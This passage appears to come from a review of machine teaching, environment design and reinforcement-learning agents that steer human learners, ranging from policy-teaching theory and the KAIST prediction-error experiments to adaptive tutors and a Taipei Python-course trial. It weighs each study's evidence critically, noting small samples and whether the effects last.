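Planning with beliefs is hard because there are so many possible beliefs. For one yes-or-no skill, P(L) can take any value between 0 and 1. Ten such skills give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of mastery, and the belief needs a probability for each unless the designer treats the skills as independent. A common shortcut is to act as if the best guess about the learner were true. This saves computation, but it gives the agent no reason to choose a setting in order to learn more about the learner.

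Related work treats such information as valuable in itself. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002) concerns systems that must find out what a user wants before helping with a decision, such as which product to buy online or which medical treatment to choose. In *Proactive Environment Design to Enhance Reward Alignment and Human Intent Prediction*, Tung (2026) proposes that robots working alongside people should also change the environment, partly to create situations that reveal more about what a person wants.

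### Machine teaching

The idea of computing the best lesson for a known learner predates most of this work. *Manipulating Predictions over Discrete Inputs in Machine Teaching* (2024) traces machine teaching to a 1995 paper by Goldman and Kearns. Machine teaching is the reverse of machine learning, which finds a model that fits given examples. The teacher starts from the model the learner should end up with and finds the examples that will produce it.

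A teacher can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. In a simple case from *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018), a learner has to locate a cut-off between 0 and 1 to within about 0.001. With randomly chosen examples, the learner needs on the order of 1,000. A learner who can choose which points to ask about can halve the remaining interval each time and needs about ten. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs only two examples, one just on each side of it. Researchers call the size of the smallest sufficient set of examples the teaching dimension.

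The teacher is given the target and the learner's algorithm, and usually has to keep the set of examples as small or as easy to provide as possible. This is a bilevel problem because the teacher's choice of examples contains the learner's own problem of fitting a model to them. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) describes computing the best set as an open problem in general, and an especially hard one when no formula links the examples to what the learner concludes. Teaching step by step and checking the learner's progress between steps can greatly reduce the number of examples needed.

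When the learner is a person, the teacher doesn't know the learning algorithm and has to assume one. *Unlearn What You Have Learned* (2018) extends machine teaching to online crowd workers by modelling learners whose memory of earlier examples fades exponentially. The best lesson for such a learner depends on both which examples the teacher picks and when each one appears.

### Policy teaching and environment design

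Machine teaching usually assumes a learner who learns from whatever examples are given. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, considered people who have goals of their own. In their main example, a simulated child walking home from school likes to stop at the park, and the parents can offer small rewards for being in certain places. The inputs are a map of the possible moves, both sides' preferences and a spending limit. The rewards can't be negative, which rules out punishment, and their expected total must stay within the limit on the route the child takes in response.

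Zhang and Parkes's main theoretical result is that finding the best incentives within a budget is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The proof uses the problem's similarity to packing a bag with a weight limit. Suppose a teacher has 10 gold stars. Encouraging one study habit takes 6 stars and is worth 8 to the teacher, while encouraging either of two others takes 5 stars and is worth 5. The first habit gives the most value per star, but choosing it leaves too few stars for another, so the total is 8. The best plan is to encourage the other two, for a total of 10. The number of possible combinations grows very quickly as habits are added. Their program solved cases with 16 places in about 20 seconds and cases with 20 places in four to seven minutes, on an ordinary computer of the time.

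The problem is much easier if the designer wants the learner to follow one exact policy. For this case, *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) gives a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

Zhang and Parkes also dealt with parents who don't know how much the child likes the park. Their program picks a set of preferences that fits the child's behaviour so far, offers rewards that would improve the route if this guess were right, and observes what the child does. If the child takes an unexpected route, the program rules out that guess and others close to it. The search ends when no remaining guess would allow a better result. The best version needed fewer than seven rounds on average. Zhang and Parkes preferred this method to asking questions, which they considered intrusive, although people who answer questions at least know that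 someone is seeking information from them.

*A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* (Zhang, Chen and Parkes, 2009) extends the idea from rewards to any limited change in a person's surroundings, such as the layout of a website whose owner wants users to contribute more. The method's inputs are the environment, a rule for how the person decides, the changes the designer may make and a goal function that scores the outcome. If the designer knows the person's preferences, one calculation is enough to choose the changes. If not, the designer changes the environment, observes the response and tries again. The number of rounds has an upper bound, but the bound can be high. With 100 possible sets of preferences, scores between 0 and 8 and a tolerance of 1, it is log₂ 8 + 100 = 103 rounds.

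The goal function in this framework can include the person's preferences, since a designer might be altruistic, but the paper analyses only goals that depend on what the person does and what the designer changes. It also assumes that the person decides by a fixed rule and doesn't think about how the designer will react. But someone who noticed that refusing one offer brought a better one would have a reason to keep refusing.

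*Cultivating Desired Behaviour* (Rabinovich, Dufton and colleagues, 2010) changes how the environment works (its transitions) instead of adding incentives, as training wheels do for a child on a bicycle. The simulated learner improves its policy in rounds, each time as though the current environment would last for ever, and doesn't know that a teacher is adjusting the environment. The teacher is given the learner's algorithm and starting state, and a target policy. It has no fixed budget, but at every round it is penalised for the gap between the learner's actual behaviour in the altered environment and the target behaviour in the original one. The penalty is therefore high if the learner strays from the target or the environment is heavily altered.

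On a 4 × 4 grid with hills and hollows, this teacher helped the learner find the shortest path in three rounds instead of four. It could also lead the learner along the edges of the grid, a detour the learner would not otherwise have chosen. Teaching the detour took four rounds and 7.17 units of the teacher's effort, compared with 2.15 units for the shortest path. On a 2 × 2 grid, the teacher made the learner go the long way round to a neighbouring square. Rewards attached to places can't produce this route, because each square along the way would have to be worth more than the one before, and the learner would step straight to the final square.

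Of these early frameworks, this one is most like the agents that change transition probabilities in laboratory games, because it treats steering as a control problem over the learner's changing state. But its results come only from simulation, and the teacher was still altering the transitions in the final round. If the teacher restored the original grid, a learner of this kind would return to the shortest path as it kept planning. The detour shows that the teacher can control behaviour while the altered environment lasts, but it is not evidence of a lasting change in the learner.

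### Designing for people who plan badly

Policy teaching assumes that people plan perfectly. In *Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers*, Yu and Ho (2022) replaced this assumption with models of two common biases. A short-sighted person ignores everything beyond a few steps. A person with present bias divides the value of a reward t days away by 1 + kt, where k measures the strength of the bias. If k is 1, $10 today is worth 10 and $11 tomorrow is worth 5.5, so the person takes the $10. If both rewards are delayed by 100 days, they are worth 0.099 and 0.108, so the person prefers to wait the extra day for the $11.

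The designer knows the environment, both sides' rewards and a model of the person's bias, and has a limited budget. The designer can either change the rewards in advance or offer a bonus at the moment of choice. Both problems are NP-hard in general, so Yu and Ho solved approximate or reformulated versions. They also proved that a designer who wrongly assumes the person plans perfectly can get almost none of the reward that the right model would bring. In simulations, their method could steer people whose interests were the exact opposite of the designer's, though it needed a larger budget.

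They then tested their designs on 300 online workers, who moved around 10 × 10 grids to collect points and could see only one to three squares ahead. Workers who played with altered rewards earned the designer 142.9 more points than a comparison group, at a cost of 73.7. Those offered bonuses earned 119.2 more, at a cost of 50.3, so the net gain was about 69 points either way. The short-sighted model predicted 54% to 69% of moves, depending on the group, and the perfect-planner model predicted 33% to 46%.

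This is direct evidence that designs computed from a model can change what people do. However, the researchers created the short-sightedness themselves by hiding most of the grid, so they knew which model to use. The workers and the designer also had the same goal, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method can steer real people against their own interests.

In *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), the agent acts on a person's own decision problem. Frictionful tasks, such as physical therapy, require long effort with little immediate reward. The agent observes the person's progress and last action. It can then do nothing, make the task feel less burdensome, for example with a badge, or make the person temporarily more patient, for example with an exercise in imagining the future. It gains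 reward when the person reaches the goal, and loses reward when the person quits and each time it intervenes.

In a simplified case, whether an intervention helps depends on how many sessions are left before the goal. Suppose reaching the goal has a reward of 10, each session has a reward of −1, giving up has a reward of 0, and the person's discount factor is 0.5. With two sessions left, carrying on is worth 10 × 0.25 − 1 − 0.5 = 1, so the person continues unaided. With three left, it is worth 1.25 − 1.75 = −0.5, so the person stops. If the agent raises the discount factor to 0.6, carrying on becomes worthwhile with three sessions left, at 2.16 − 1.96 = 0.2, but not with four, at 1.30 − 2.18 = −0.88. The agent should therefore intervene when three sessions are left, because an intervention is unnecessary at two and would not be enough at four.

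Nofshin and colleagues proved that the best policy always has this shape for people whose progress runs along a single line, and that the simple model is good enough for any more complicated person whose best policy has the same shape. The simple model also lets the agent learn from less data. A model-free agent needed hundreds of simulated attempts before it did better than random intervention, and a real patient would probably have quit by then. The agent with the simple model adapted fastest when the model was correct, and it beat the alternatives in 9 of 12 tests in which the model was slightly wrong. When the model was further off, the agent sometimes did worse than simpler methods, especially if it misjudged the person's distance from the goal.

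Nofshin and colleagues tested their agent only on simulated people, and their main results leave out those whom even a perfectly informed agent could not have helped. They assumed that each intervention wears off at once, to avoid a POMDP, and that the person isn't learning. Their agent changes what someone does today, whereas a teaching agent in the full sense changes what the person will do later. They restrict its use to people who already have a long-term goal, and say the agent must not change that goal.

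### Training the agent

When the person does learn, the agent usually has to find a policy by trial and error, which it can do with simulated learners. Training and use follow six steps.

1. Fit the learner models. Researchers record people's choices under a range of settings and fit a model to each person, which gives them a population of simulated learners.
2. Simulate. A program picks one of these learners and starts a game.
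3. Choose the parameters. The agent takes in the state of the game and its estimate of the learner's state, then outputs a setting. It sometimes picks one at random so that it also tries settings it would otherwise pass over.
4. Update the policy. The simulated learner acts and learns, and the program calculates the agent's reward. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes settings that led to high totals more likely in similar situations. Steps 2 to 4 repeat over many games and many learners.
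5. Freeze the policy. Researchers stop the updates and test the agent on simulated learners that it did not meet in training.
6. Deploy it to people. The agent's rule stays fixed, but the agent still adapts to each person because its estimate of their state changes with every choice they make.

Freezing the policy keeps the agent from running random trials on people and lets researchers attribute any effect to one known policy. During training, the program can read a simulated learner's expectations and calculate the prediction error exactly. With a person, the learner model has to estimate that error, and if the model is wrong, the estimate could indicate success even though the person's expectations changed in a different way. Researchers need evidence from outside the model, such as the person's later choices, to tell whether the agent has steered that person.

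## Experiments that steer people through their prediction errors

The most direct tests of whether an agent trained on simulated learners can steer people come from Sang Wan Lee's laboratory at KAIST, a university in South Korea. The work grew out of experiment design. In 2018 the laboratory presented a conference abstract, "Designing an experiment without a human experimenter", and Shin, Lee and colleagues (2019) followed it with a workshop paper, *Designing Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Tasks without Human Guidance*. A program that can find the game settings that best separate two kinds of learning can also search for settings that encourage one of them, and the laboratory's later studies try to do this.

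### Raising and lowering surprise in a two-stage game

Shin and colleagues used a two-stage game in which players collect tokens worth money and the agent sets the transition odds and the goal. *On the Reliability and Generalizability of Brain-inspired Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) describes how researchers use the odds and the goal to favour one strategy over the other.

The odds affect the state prediction error, and the goals affect the reward prediction error. In some trials only one kind of token counts, and that kind keeps changing. In others the player may pursue any token. Suppose the left button usually leads to a silver token worth 25 cents, and a model-free player has come to value the button at 25. If the next trial pays only for blue tokens, pressing left earns nothing and the reward prediction error is −25. Changing the goal often keeps this error large, which makes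 habits unreliable and gives planning the advantage.

The agent's objective included only the state prediction error, and a change of goal can affect that error only by changing which buttons the player presses. Say a player has often pressed left and correctly estimates the odds of its two outcomes at 0.9 and 0.1. The mean error on that button is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The player has rarely pressed right, which has equally lopsided odds, and still thinks its two outcomes equally likely, so the mean error there is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.50. A new goal that makes the right button more promising therefore raises the error for a while. An agent told to maximise the error could raise it by changing the goal often. But frequent changes of goal also favour planning, which this version of the agent was supposed to discourage, so its score could improve while the player moved in the opposite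 direction from the one the designer wanted. Shin and colleagues don't describe in their abstracts which settings each version of the agent came to prefer, so it is unclear whether this happened.

The researchers fitted a separate model to each of the 82 people, so a policy that worked on one simulated learner might have failed on another. They checked this with a model permutation analysis. In such a test, researchers train an agent on some people's models, swap in other people's, and see whether the agent still moves the error as intended. Shin and colleagues concluded that a single policy worked for everyone, and that the agent could therefore be used with real people without further training.

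That conclusion covers differences between people that the learner model can express, such as their learning rates. If all the simulated learners follow the same kind of equations, swapping them can't reveal a mistake in the equations. The earlier findings on action sequences and misunderstood instructions suggest that such mistakes are possible in two-stage games. A policy could pass the permutation test on all 82 models and still fail on a person who plans with a wrong idea of the rules.

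The test on 21 new people addressed this weakness. They played the game in a brain scanner while the trained agent chose the settings, and the researchers reported that the agent succeeded. In the workshop abstract they claimed control of goal-directed learning, while in the later conference abstract Shin claimed control of goal-directed behaviour. The claim about behaviour is easier to defend, since a player can behave differently under different odds without having learned to approach decisions differently.

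Neither abstract reports the effect size or names the behavioural measure. Even if all 21 people played under both versions of the agent, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 0.64 standard deviations. Small studies that do find an effect also tend to overestimate it. The result is an encouraging first demonstration, but it provides little evidence of how strongly an agent could influence a typical player.

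Kim and colleagues had already shown that transition odds set by hand affect how much people plan, so a difference between the version that lowers the error and the version that raises it could come from the settings alone, whatever order the agent chose. A third condition that used the same settings equally often but in random order would show what the agent itself contributes. Shin's stated reason for building the agent was that people find it hard to predict how changing a task will affect goal-directed learning. A comparison with settings chosen by an experienced experimenter would test whether the agent predicts this better.

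A player may also plan more for a simpler reason than a change in how they weigh the two strategies. Kool and colleagues thought that people planned more in their redesigned task probably because planning earned higher rewards, but noted that people might instead have reacted to the task's fully predictable transitions or its negative rewards. An agent that lowers the state prediction error also makes transitions more predictable, which might likewise explain why the player plans more.

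### What the brain scans can show

Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, measures changes in blood oxygen that lag nerve cell activity by a few seconds. To find a learning signal, researchers usually run a learner model through the same trials as the person, calculate the prediction error on each one, and look for brain regions whose activity rises and falls with it. Shin and colleagues found effects of task control in the insula, a fold of cortex hidden behind the temples, and in the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the front of the brain. Earlier studies had linked both regions to the state prediction error.

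For steering to work as the researchers intended, the settings must change how surprised the player is, the surprise must change how much the player trusts planning, and this trust must change the player's choices. Activity in brain regions that track the state prediction error supports the first step, because it makes it more likely that the agent changed what players expected as well as what happened on the screen. But an unlikely screen surprises players whether they are planning or acting from habit, so this activity is weak evidence that their strategy changed.

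The insula is also a poor marker for any single process, because it responds to surprises about rewards, sights and other people. Unpredictable transitions in a game may demand more attention or cause more frustration. A more specific test would check whether planned values predicted choices and brain activity more strongly when the agent lowered the prediction error than when it raised it.

Ding found both kinds of learning signal in scans of a large number of people, which provides some reassurance about the measurements. No agent was steering the players, so the result supports using such signals to study learning but does not replicate the control experiment.

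### Learning a cause from one example

The laboratory's second main study is about how people decide what caused an event. It builds on a distinction between gradual learning and one-shot learning, in which a person draws a conclusion from a single experience. *Neural Computations Mediating One-Shot Learning in the Human Brain* (Lee, O'Doherty and Shimojo, 2015) introduced a task that can produce both kinds of learning.

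In the main version, 20 people lay in a scanner and completed 40 rounds of five trials. On each trial, the person watched five abstract pictures appear one at a time and then saw whether they had won or lost money. Over a round, one picture appeared 16 times, another eight times and a third once. Four trials ended with a win of $10 and one with a loss of $50. People made no choices during the trials. At the end of each round, they rated from 0 to 10 how likely each picture was to cause the rare outcome. Their ratings affected a bonus at the end of the experiment.

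When the picture that appeared only once came up in the same trial as the loss, most people rated it the most likely cause after that single pairing. How long before the loss the picture had appeared made no detectable difference. When the same kind of picture came up before an ordinary win, people did not blame it for the loss. Two follow-up experiments with another 27 people found the same pattern. Whether the rare outcome was a gain or a loss made no significant difference, though the amount of money had a modest effect.

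Lee and his co-authors explained this with a model in which the learner keeps a range of possible answers to the question of how strongly each picture causes the outcome. The mean of this range is the picture's causal strength, and its variance is the causal uncertainty. The learner then gives most of their attention to the picture with the greatest remaining uncertainty. Write u for a picture's causal uncertainty and α for its learning rate. For picture i,

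αᵢ = exp(τuᵢ) / Σ exp(τuⱼ)

where the sum covers all the pictures and τ (tau) controls how much small differences in uncertainty matter. If three pictures are equally uncertain, each has a learning rate of one third, and the learner sorts them out gradually. Now suppose τ is 50, two familiar pictures have uncertainties of 0.02 and a new one has 0.08. The new picture's learning rate is 54.6 / (2.7 + 2.7 + 54.6) = 0.91, so one outcome is almost enough to settle what the learner believes about it.

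The researchers also tested a simpler explanation, that people blame whatever is new. About 40% of the moments when their model predicted the fastest learning (the top tenth of learning rates) involved familiar pictures. In rounds where the new picture had come before an ordinary win, people blamed the familiar pictures more strongly for the loss if the model predicted one-shot learning. The model also predicted ratings better than seven alternatives, including one based on novelty alone.

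The scans fitted this account. Activity in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory for particular events, rose only when the predicted learning rate was in the top tenth. Activity in part of the lateral prefrontal cortex followed causal uncertainty, and it was more closely tied to hippocampal activity when the predicted learning rate was that high. The researchers suggest that the prefrontal region may activate the hippocampus when a person needs to learn from one event, but they acknowledge that correlated activity may not be enough to show that one region controls the other.

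This model gives a teaching agent another way to change beliefs besides acting on the prediction error, as the agent in the two-stage game does. By controlling causal uncertainty, an agent can change the learning rate, and so how many examples a person needs. *Importance of prefrontal meta control in human-like reinforcement learning* describes the choice between gradual and one-shot learning as a trade-off between good predictions and limited time.

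### Steering causal judgments in 126 people

In *Controlling human causal inference through in silico task design*, Lee, Heo and Lee (2024) trained a neural network to design causal learning experiments. The network learned how to set the task's variables by playing against a model of human causal inference. They report that it could handle complex causal structures. In experiments with 126 people, its designs affected both how well participants performed and how efficiently they learned. This work appeared as a full, peer-reviewed paper in *Cell Reports*, whereas Shin and colleagues presented their study of the two-stage game as abstracts.

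The 2015 task illustrates how such control could work. To produce one-shot learning, an agent could show two pictures many times before the ordinary outcome, until the learner was fairly sure what they did, and then introduce a new picture just before a new outcome. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty would concern the new picture, so the learner would draw a conclusion about it at once. To slow learning down, the agent could show all the pictures equally often and mix up their outcomes, which would keep their uncertainties at similar levels. The agent could produce either result through the order and frequency of the pictures, without telling the learner anything about causes.

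Lee and colleagues also report that their policy reflects one-shot learning, which they regard as intrinsic to human causal inference. This is weaker evidence about people than it may seem, because an agent trained on a learner model that includes a one-shot mechanism should discover that mechanism if it is useful, whether or not people have it. The support for the claim comes from the human participants in 2015 and in the later experiments.

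With 126 participants, the study can detect smaller effects than the two-stage game study can. An even split into two groups would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, and more groups would lower that chance. The abstract does not state how large the effects on performance and efficiency were. Their practical importance depends on their size and on what the designs were compared with. Designs that speed up learning should do better than random designs of the same length, because extra examples alone would help people.

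Efficient learning can also produce false beliefs. In the 2015 task, people formed a strong opinion about a picture they had seen once, although other pictures had appeared before the same loss. The 2015 paper suggests that research on rapid learning might help explain superstition and delusional reasoning, in which people settle on the wrong cause. An agent rewarded for how quickly people reach a confident judgment could make them confidently wrong, so the designer needs to score the judgment against the actual cause.

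### Looking for lasting change

Both agents changed a task while people were doing it. Someone who plans more during a game with predictable transitions may return to old habits as soon as the game ends. Shin and colleagues' abstracts describe no test after the scanning session or in a different task, so their study provides evidence of control during the game but leaves open whether the effects last.

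In *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control*, Grosskurth, Bach and colleagues (2019) had 20 healthy people play the two-step task in five training sessions. They were interested in training because earlier work had linked compulsion and addiction to excessive reliance on model-free control. They tracked the balance between the two strategies with computational models and found no substantial change. This suggests that repeated play is not enough to make people plan more, at least over five sessions in healthy adults. However, no agent adapted the task to the participants, so a well-chosen series of settings could still succeed.

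A later project from the KAIST laboratory targets the learner's characteristics directly. *Reshaping Human Cognitive Processes through Model Parameter Loss Minimization* (Ryoo, 2025), a conference abstract, describes a method for reducing biases in memory and inference. The method borrows from neural network training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the network to reduce a measure of error called the loss. Here the loss is the distance between the parameters of a model fitted to the learner and those of a target model.

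Ryoo and two co-authors first had 97 people play a two-step game that also relied on recall, recorded their choices and confidence, and fitted a model to each person. They based the target parameters on the best performers. For each new trainee, a program then generated sequences of game stimuli intended to move the trainee's parameters toward the target.

Suppose, for example, that memory retention and learning rate are the only two parameters, and that a trainee has values of 0.6 and 0.2 while the target has 0.8 and 0.3. The straight-line distance between them is √(0.2² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.22. If the learner model predicts that one sequence would move the trainee to 0.7 and 0.25, the distance would fall to 0.11. If it predicts that another would change only the learning rate, to 0.3, the distance would fall to 0.20, so the program would choose the first sequence.

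The second experiment had 36 participants, including a control group. The control group's decisions improved with repetition, but the trained group's improved significantly more. The trained group's metacognitive efficiency also rose, which means that their confidence became a better guide to whether they were right, after accounting for how well they performed. Ryoo attributes these gains to the trainees' parameters moving towards the target.

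The control group makes this better evidence that training had an effect than a before-and-after comparison would be, but the study is small. With two groups of 18, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were nearly one standard deviation. The explanation for the gains is less certain than the gains themselves, because the same model was used to choose the training and to measure the change in parameters. A trainee who came to understand the game better could also end up with parameters closer to those of the best players. If the trained group also did better weeks later in a game with different pictures and rules, it would be more plausible that training had changed their memory or inference.

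With this method, the designer chooses what sort of learner a person should become and treats any distance from that target as bias, whereas in the two-stage game the designer chose whether to raise or lower an error. The best players of one game are a convenient target, but a high learning rate that helps in a changing game would make someone overreact to chance events in a stable one.

Other projects by the laboratory extend the approach. KAIST lists a 2023 conference abstract by Shin on controlling cortical and striatal reinforcement learning with a "meta prediction error", and two abstracts for a 2025 conference. One is on automated task design, and the other is on the Deep Neural Experimenter, which, according to its title, adapts tasks to improve people's one-shot inference. In 2024 the laboratory also won a grant to connect experiment design, a brain model and a brain-signal decoder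 in a closed loop. If that works, an agent could check its estimate of what a person is thinking against brain activity as well as choices, though the decoder would add its own errors.

These control studies all come from the same laboratory, so a shared flaw in its tasks or learner models could affect several of them. Dezfouli (2020), from another research group, used a related method to exploit weaknesses in people's choices. It did not try to control their state prediction errors, so it is not a replication. The most useful check would be for an outside team to run the trained agent from the two-stage game on new players, with random settings as a comparison and a follow-up game in which no agent controls the odds.

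## Tutors that choose the next exercise

The KAIST agents steered people through games that researchers had built for the purpose. Tutoring programs do something similar in ordinary teaching when they pick a student's next exercise. Choosing exercises was one of the first uses of the mathematics behind reinforcement learning. Ronald Howard, a pioneer of Markov decision processes, suggested in 1960 that computers could tailor the order of instruction to each student. His doctoral student Richard Smallwood tried this with real students in a dissertation two years later.

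The exercises are the learner's environment in these systems. The tutor observes the student's answers, and sometimes their response time or number of attempts, to estimate what they know or how fast they are improving. It may then choose the next exercise, its difficulty, or the kind of activity, such as a worked example or a quiz. Its reward may be the number of skills mastered, the time saved or a test score. Most tutors do not estimate prediction errors in the sense used in the laboratory work. A wrong answer to a fractions problem suggests that the student hasn't mastered fractions, but the tutor doesn't estimate what the student expected or how much the correction surprised them.

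In 1972 the psychologist Richard Atkinson applied this approach to German vocabulary. In his model, each word was unlearned, temporarily learned or permanently learned, and a student could forget a temporarily learned word. The reward was one point for each word permanently learned at the end, which a delayed test would measure. The best plan for the whole course was too hard to compute, so at each step his method chose the word most likely to become permanently learned with the next practice.

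A tutor's reward can change which exercise it should choose. Many tutors that use knowledge tracing keep giving exercises on a skill until P(L), the estimated probability of mastery, passes 0.95. Suppose a student has time for one more exercise, with P(L) at 0.94 for adding fractions and 0.20 for multiplying them, and with the slip, guess and learning probabilities from the earlier example (0.1, 0.2 and 0.2). A tutor rewarded for each skill that passes 0.95 would choose addition, because the student has an 86% chance of answering correctly, which would raise the estimate to 0.99, while one answer can't take multiplication past the threshold. A tutor rewarded for skills actually learned would choose multiplication, because that exercise raises the chance that the student has mastered the skill by 0.80 × 0.2 = 0.16, compared with 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.012 for addition.

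### Planning over a hidden state of knowledge

Rafferty, Brunskill and colleagues (2016), in *Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning*, treated teaching as a POMDP in which the tutor tries to teach a concept as quickly as possible. Students had to work out which number each letter stood for in one task, and find the rule behind a set of numbers, such as "odd numbers" or "numbers between 15 and 25", in the other.

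The tutor had three kinds of activity. An example gives the student new information but reveals nothing about what they know. A quiz does the reverse. A question followed by the correct answer does both. Suppose the tutor is considering an example that takes 10 seconds to show, and a 4-second quiz would reveal whether the student already knows what it teaches. If the tutor thinks there is an 80% chance that they do, giving the quiz first takes 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 seconds on average, compared with 10 seconds for showing the example straight away. If the chance is only 30%, giving the quiz first takes an average of 4 + 0.7 × 10 = 11 seconds, so the tutor should skip it.

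With many possible activities and several steps to plan, the tutor searches through a tree of possible futures:

1. It starts from its current belief about what the student knows.
2. It samples a few items and considers each one as an example, a quiz and a question with feedback.
3. For every response the student could give, it calculates how likely that response is and what the tutor should believe afterwards.
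4. It repeats the process from each of these new beliefs down to a fixed depth, where a rough formula estimates the cost of the teaching still to come.
5. It carries out the activity with the lowest expected total cost, updates its belief from the student's real response, and plans again.

At regular intervals the student takes a test, and teaching ends when every answer is correct.

Rafferty and colleagues tried three learner models, which differ in how much the student remembers. Suppose the letters A, B and C stand for 0, 1 and 2 in that order, and the tutor shows that A + B = 1 and then that A + C = 2. A student who remembers both examples can rule out every other answer. A student who forgets earlier examples holds one guess at a time and, when an example contradicts it, switches to any guess that fits that example. That student could then believe that A is 2, B is 1 and C is 0, which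 fits the second sum but not the first. A tutor that assumes perfect memory would treat this student as having learned the correct values.

Rafferty and colleagues found that planning could make learning faster than their baselines in both tasks, in simulations and in experiments with people. The human evidence is limited, however. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey earlier trials in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. They list a test of the letter task with 40 online participants, in which planning saved time compared with a random order only under some conditions.

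Planning's advantage over baselines smarter than random teaching is doubtful. Brückner and Nioche (2020), in *[Re] Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning*, rebuilt the system and repeated the simulations, without human participants. Their results for the letter task mostly matched the originals. In the number task, planning beat random teaching but had no clear advantage over a simple rule that always picks the most informative activity. None of the three learner models was clearly the best for planning. The planner that assumed perfect memory tended to overestimate what simulated students knew and did not detect when its estimate no longer matched their knowledge.

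### Rewarding recent progress

A tutor can also choose exercises without a detailed model of what the student knows. Bandit methods, named after slot machines, choose repeatedly among several options while learning which works best. For a tutor, the options are types of exercise, and the measure of success can be the student's recent progress on each. Manuel Lopes, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Benjamin Clément and a colleague developed a bandit method for teaching arithmetic to young children.

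A simple version of the tutor measures progress on each type of exercise by taking the student's last eight answers and subtracting the success rate on the first four from the success rate on the last four. Suppose a student got all eight additions right, went from one right in four to three right in four on fractions, and got every equation wrong. Progress is 1 − 1 = 0 on additions, 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 on fractions and 0 − 0 = 0 on equations, so the tutor would favour fractions. It passes over exercises that are too easy or too hard without anyone having to specify the right difficulty.

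The tutor then updates a running weight for each type of exercise, for example by adding 70% of the old weight to 30% of the latest progress. It usually picks types in proportion to their weights, but sometimes it gives every type an equal chance, because a student who couldn't solve equations last week may be ready for them now. If fractions have a weight of 0.3, the two other types have weights of 0.1 each, and the tutor ignores the weights a fifth of the time, the student gets fractions with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.33 = 0.55.

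The method is simple, but eight answers give a noisy measure of progress. A student who is learning nothing and gets half the questions right by luck will often appear to improve or decline by 0.35 or more, the standard deviation of the difference in the share correct between two groups of four such answers. The tutor also measures progress on practice answers, which can improve without lasting learning. It chooses exercises using only the recent progress on each type, so it does not favor a dull exercise that the student will need for an interesting one later, unless a teacher adds such prerequisites by hand.

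Chung and colleagues' survey includes two classroom trials that compared these bandits with sequences designed by a human expert. The first, published in 2015, tested 400 children aged seven and eight and found mixed results on their test scores. The second, published in 2024, found a significant effect on test scores among 265 second-grade pupils. An expert's sequence is a demanding comparison, so the second result is good evidence that rewarding progress can work in primary-school mathematics.

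### How often learned sequences beat simpler ones

By 2019, more than half of the studies comparing a sequence found by reinforcement learning with a baseline had reported a significant advantage for the learned sequence. The method had worked best when researchers built in theories from cognitive psychology instead of relying on data alone. Testing a planned sequence on past data, in ways that did not depend heavily on one learner model, also helped. Both precautions reduce the risk of choosing a sequence that scores well only because of errors in the learner model.

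How well a learned sequence does depends a great deal on what it is compared with. Of the ten trials in Chung and colleagues' list that compared it only with random choices, six found a significant benefit, though two of these found it only under certain conditions or for students with little prior knowledge. Five other trials measured test scores against an orderly alternative, such as problems of rising difficulty, and none found a significant difference. These five are closer to the practical question, since no teacher assigns problems at random. However, they were small, with 69 to 212 students each, and even the largest had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.38 standard deviations. The list is also incomplete, because the researchers found many of the trials with the help of language models before checking them by hand.

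Larger trials often test more than the order of exercises. One trial with 2,901 secondary-school students in the United Kingdom compared the whole Eedi learning platform with existing teaching and found a significant effect on test scores. A trial of another platform, Doodle, with about 1,900 children in Belize found gains in English but no significant gain in mathematics. Some older programs came with extra training for teachers, which could have produced part of their benefit.

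In *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities*, Bassen and colleagues (2020) built an agent that learned to schedule activities in an online linear algebra course while people took it. The agent didn't need labels for the skills in each activity or data from earlier students. According to *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning*, its reward was based on the change in a person's test score from before the course to after it, which measures learning more directly than correct answers in practice do. The agent did better than two other ways of assigning activities when Bassen and colleagues considered learning gains, the number of assignments and dropout together. This combined result is useful to someone running a course, but it doesn't establish that the people who finished learned more, because a shorter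 course or fewer dropouts could account for part of the agent's advantage.

### The Taiwan trial

Chung and colleagues ran a much larger test of exercise order alone, first posted as a preprint in March 2026. High-school students in Taipei took a five-month Python course. They all had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which was based on OpenAI's GPT-4o and instructed not to give away answers. Half the students received practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while a reinforcement learning system chose the difficulty of each problem for the other half. Angel Chung, the first author, says in the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight* that a responsive chatbot is not enough because students often don't know which question to ask.

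The usual form of knowledge tracing did not suit this course. Hardly anyone got a program right on the first attempt, and everyone got it right eventually, because students could submit as often as they liked and had to succeed before moving on. The number of submissions was also a poor measure, because some students resubmit after every small change. A language model therefore read each student's successive versions and counted only meaningful attempts, such as adding a check for invalid input, while ignoring minor changes such as corrected spacing.

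The system's estimate of a student rests on three numbers: the gap g that practice can close, the effort c that the student will still need after long practice, and the learning speed τ. The expected effort E starts at c + g. After a problem of difficulty a, from 0 for easy to 3 for very hard, it becomes

new E = c + (E − c) exp(−τ(1.2 + a))

and the expected number of meaningful attempts at that problem is 0.9(1 + a) times the new E. Take a slow learner with g = 3, c = 1 and τ = 0.2. An easy problem lowers E from 4 to 3.4, and a very hard one lowers it to 2.3 but would take about eight attempts instead of three.

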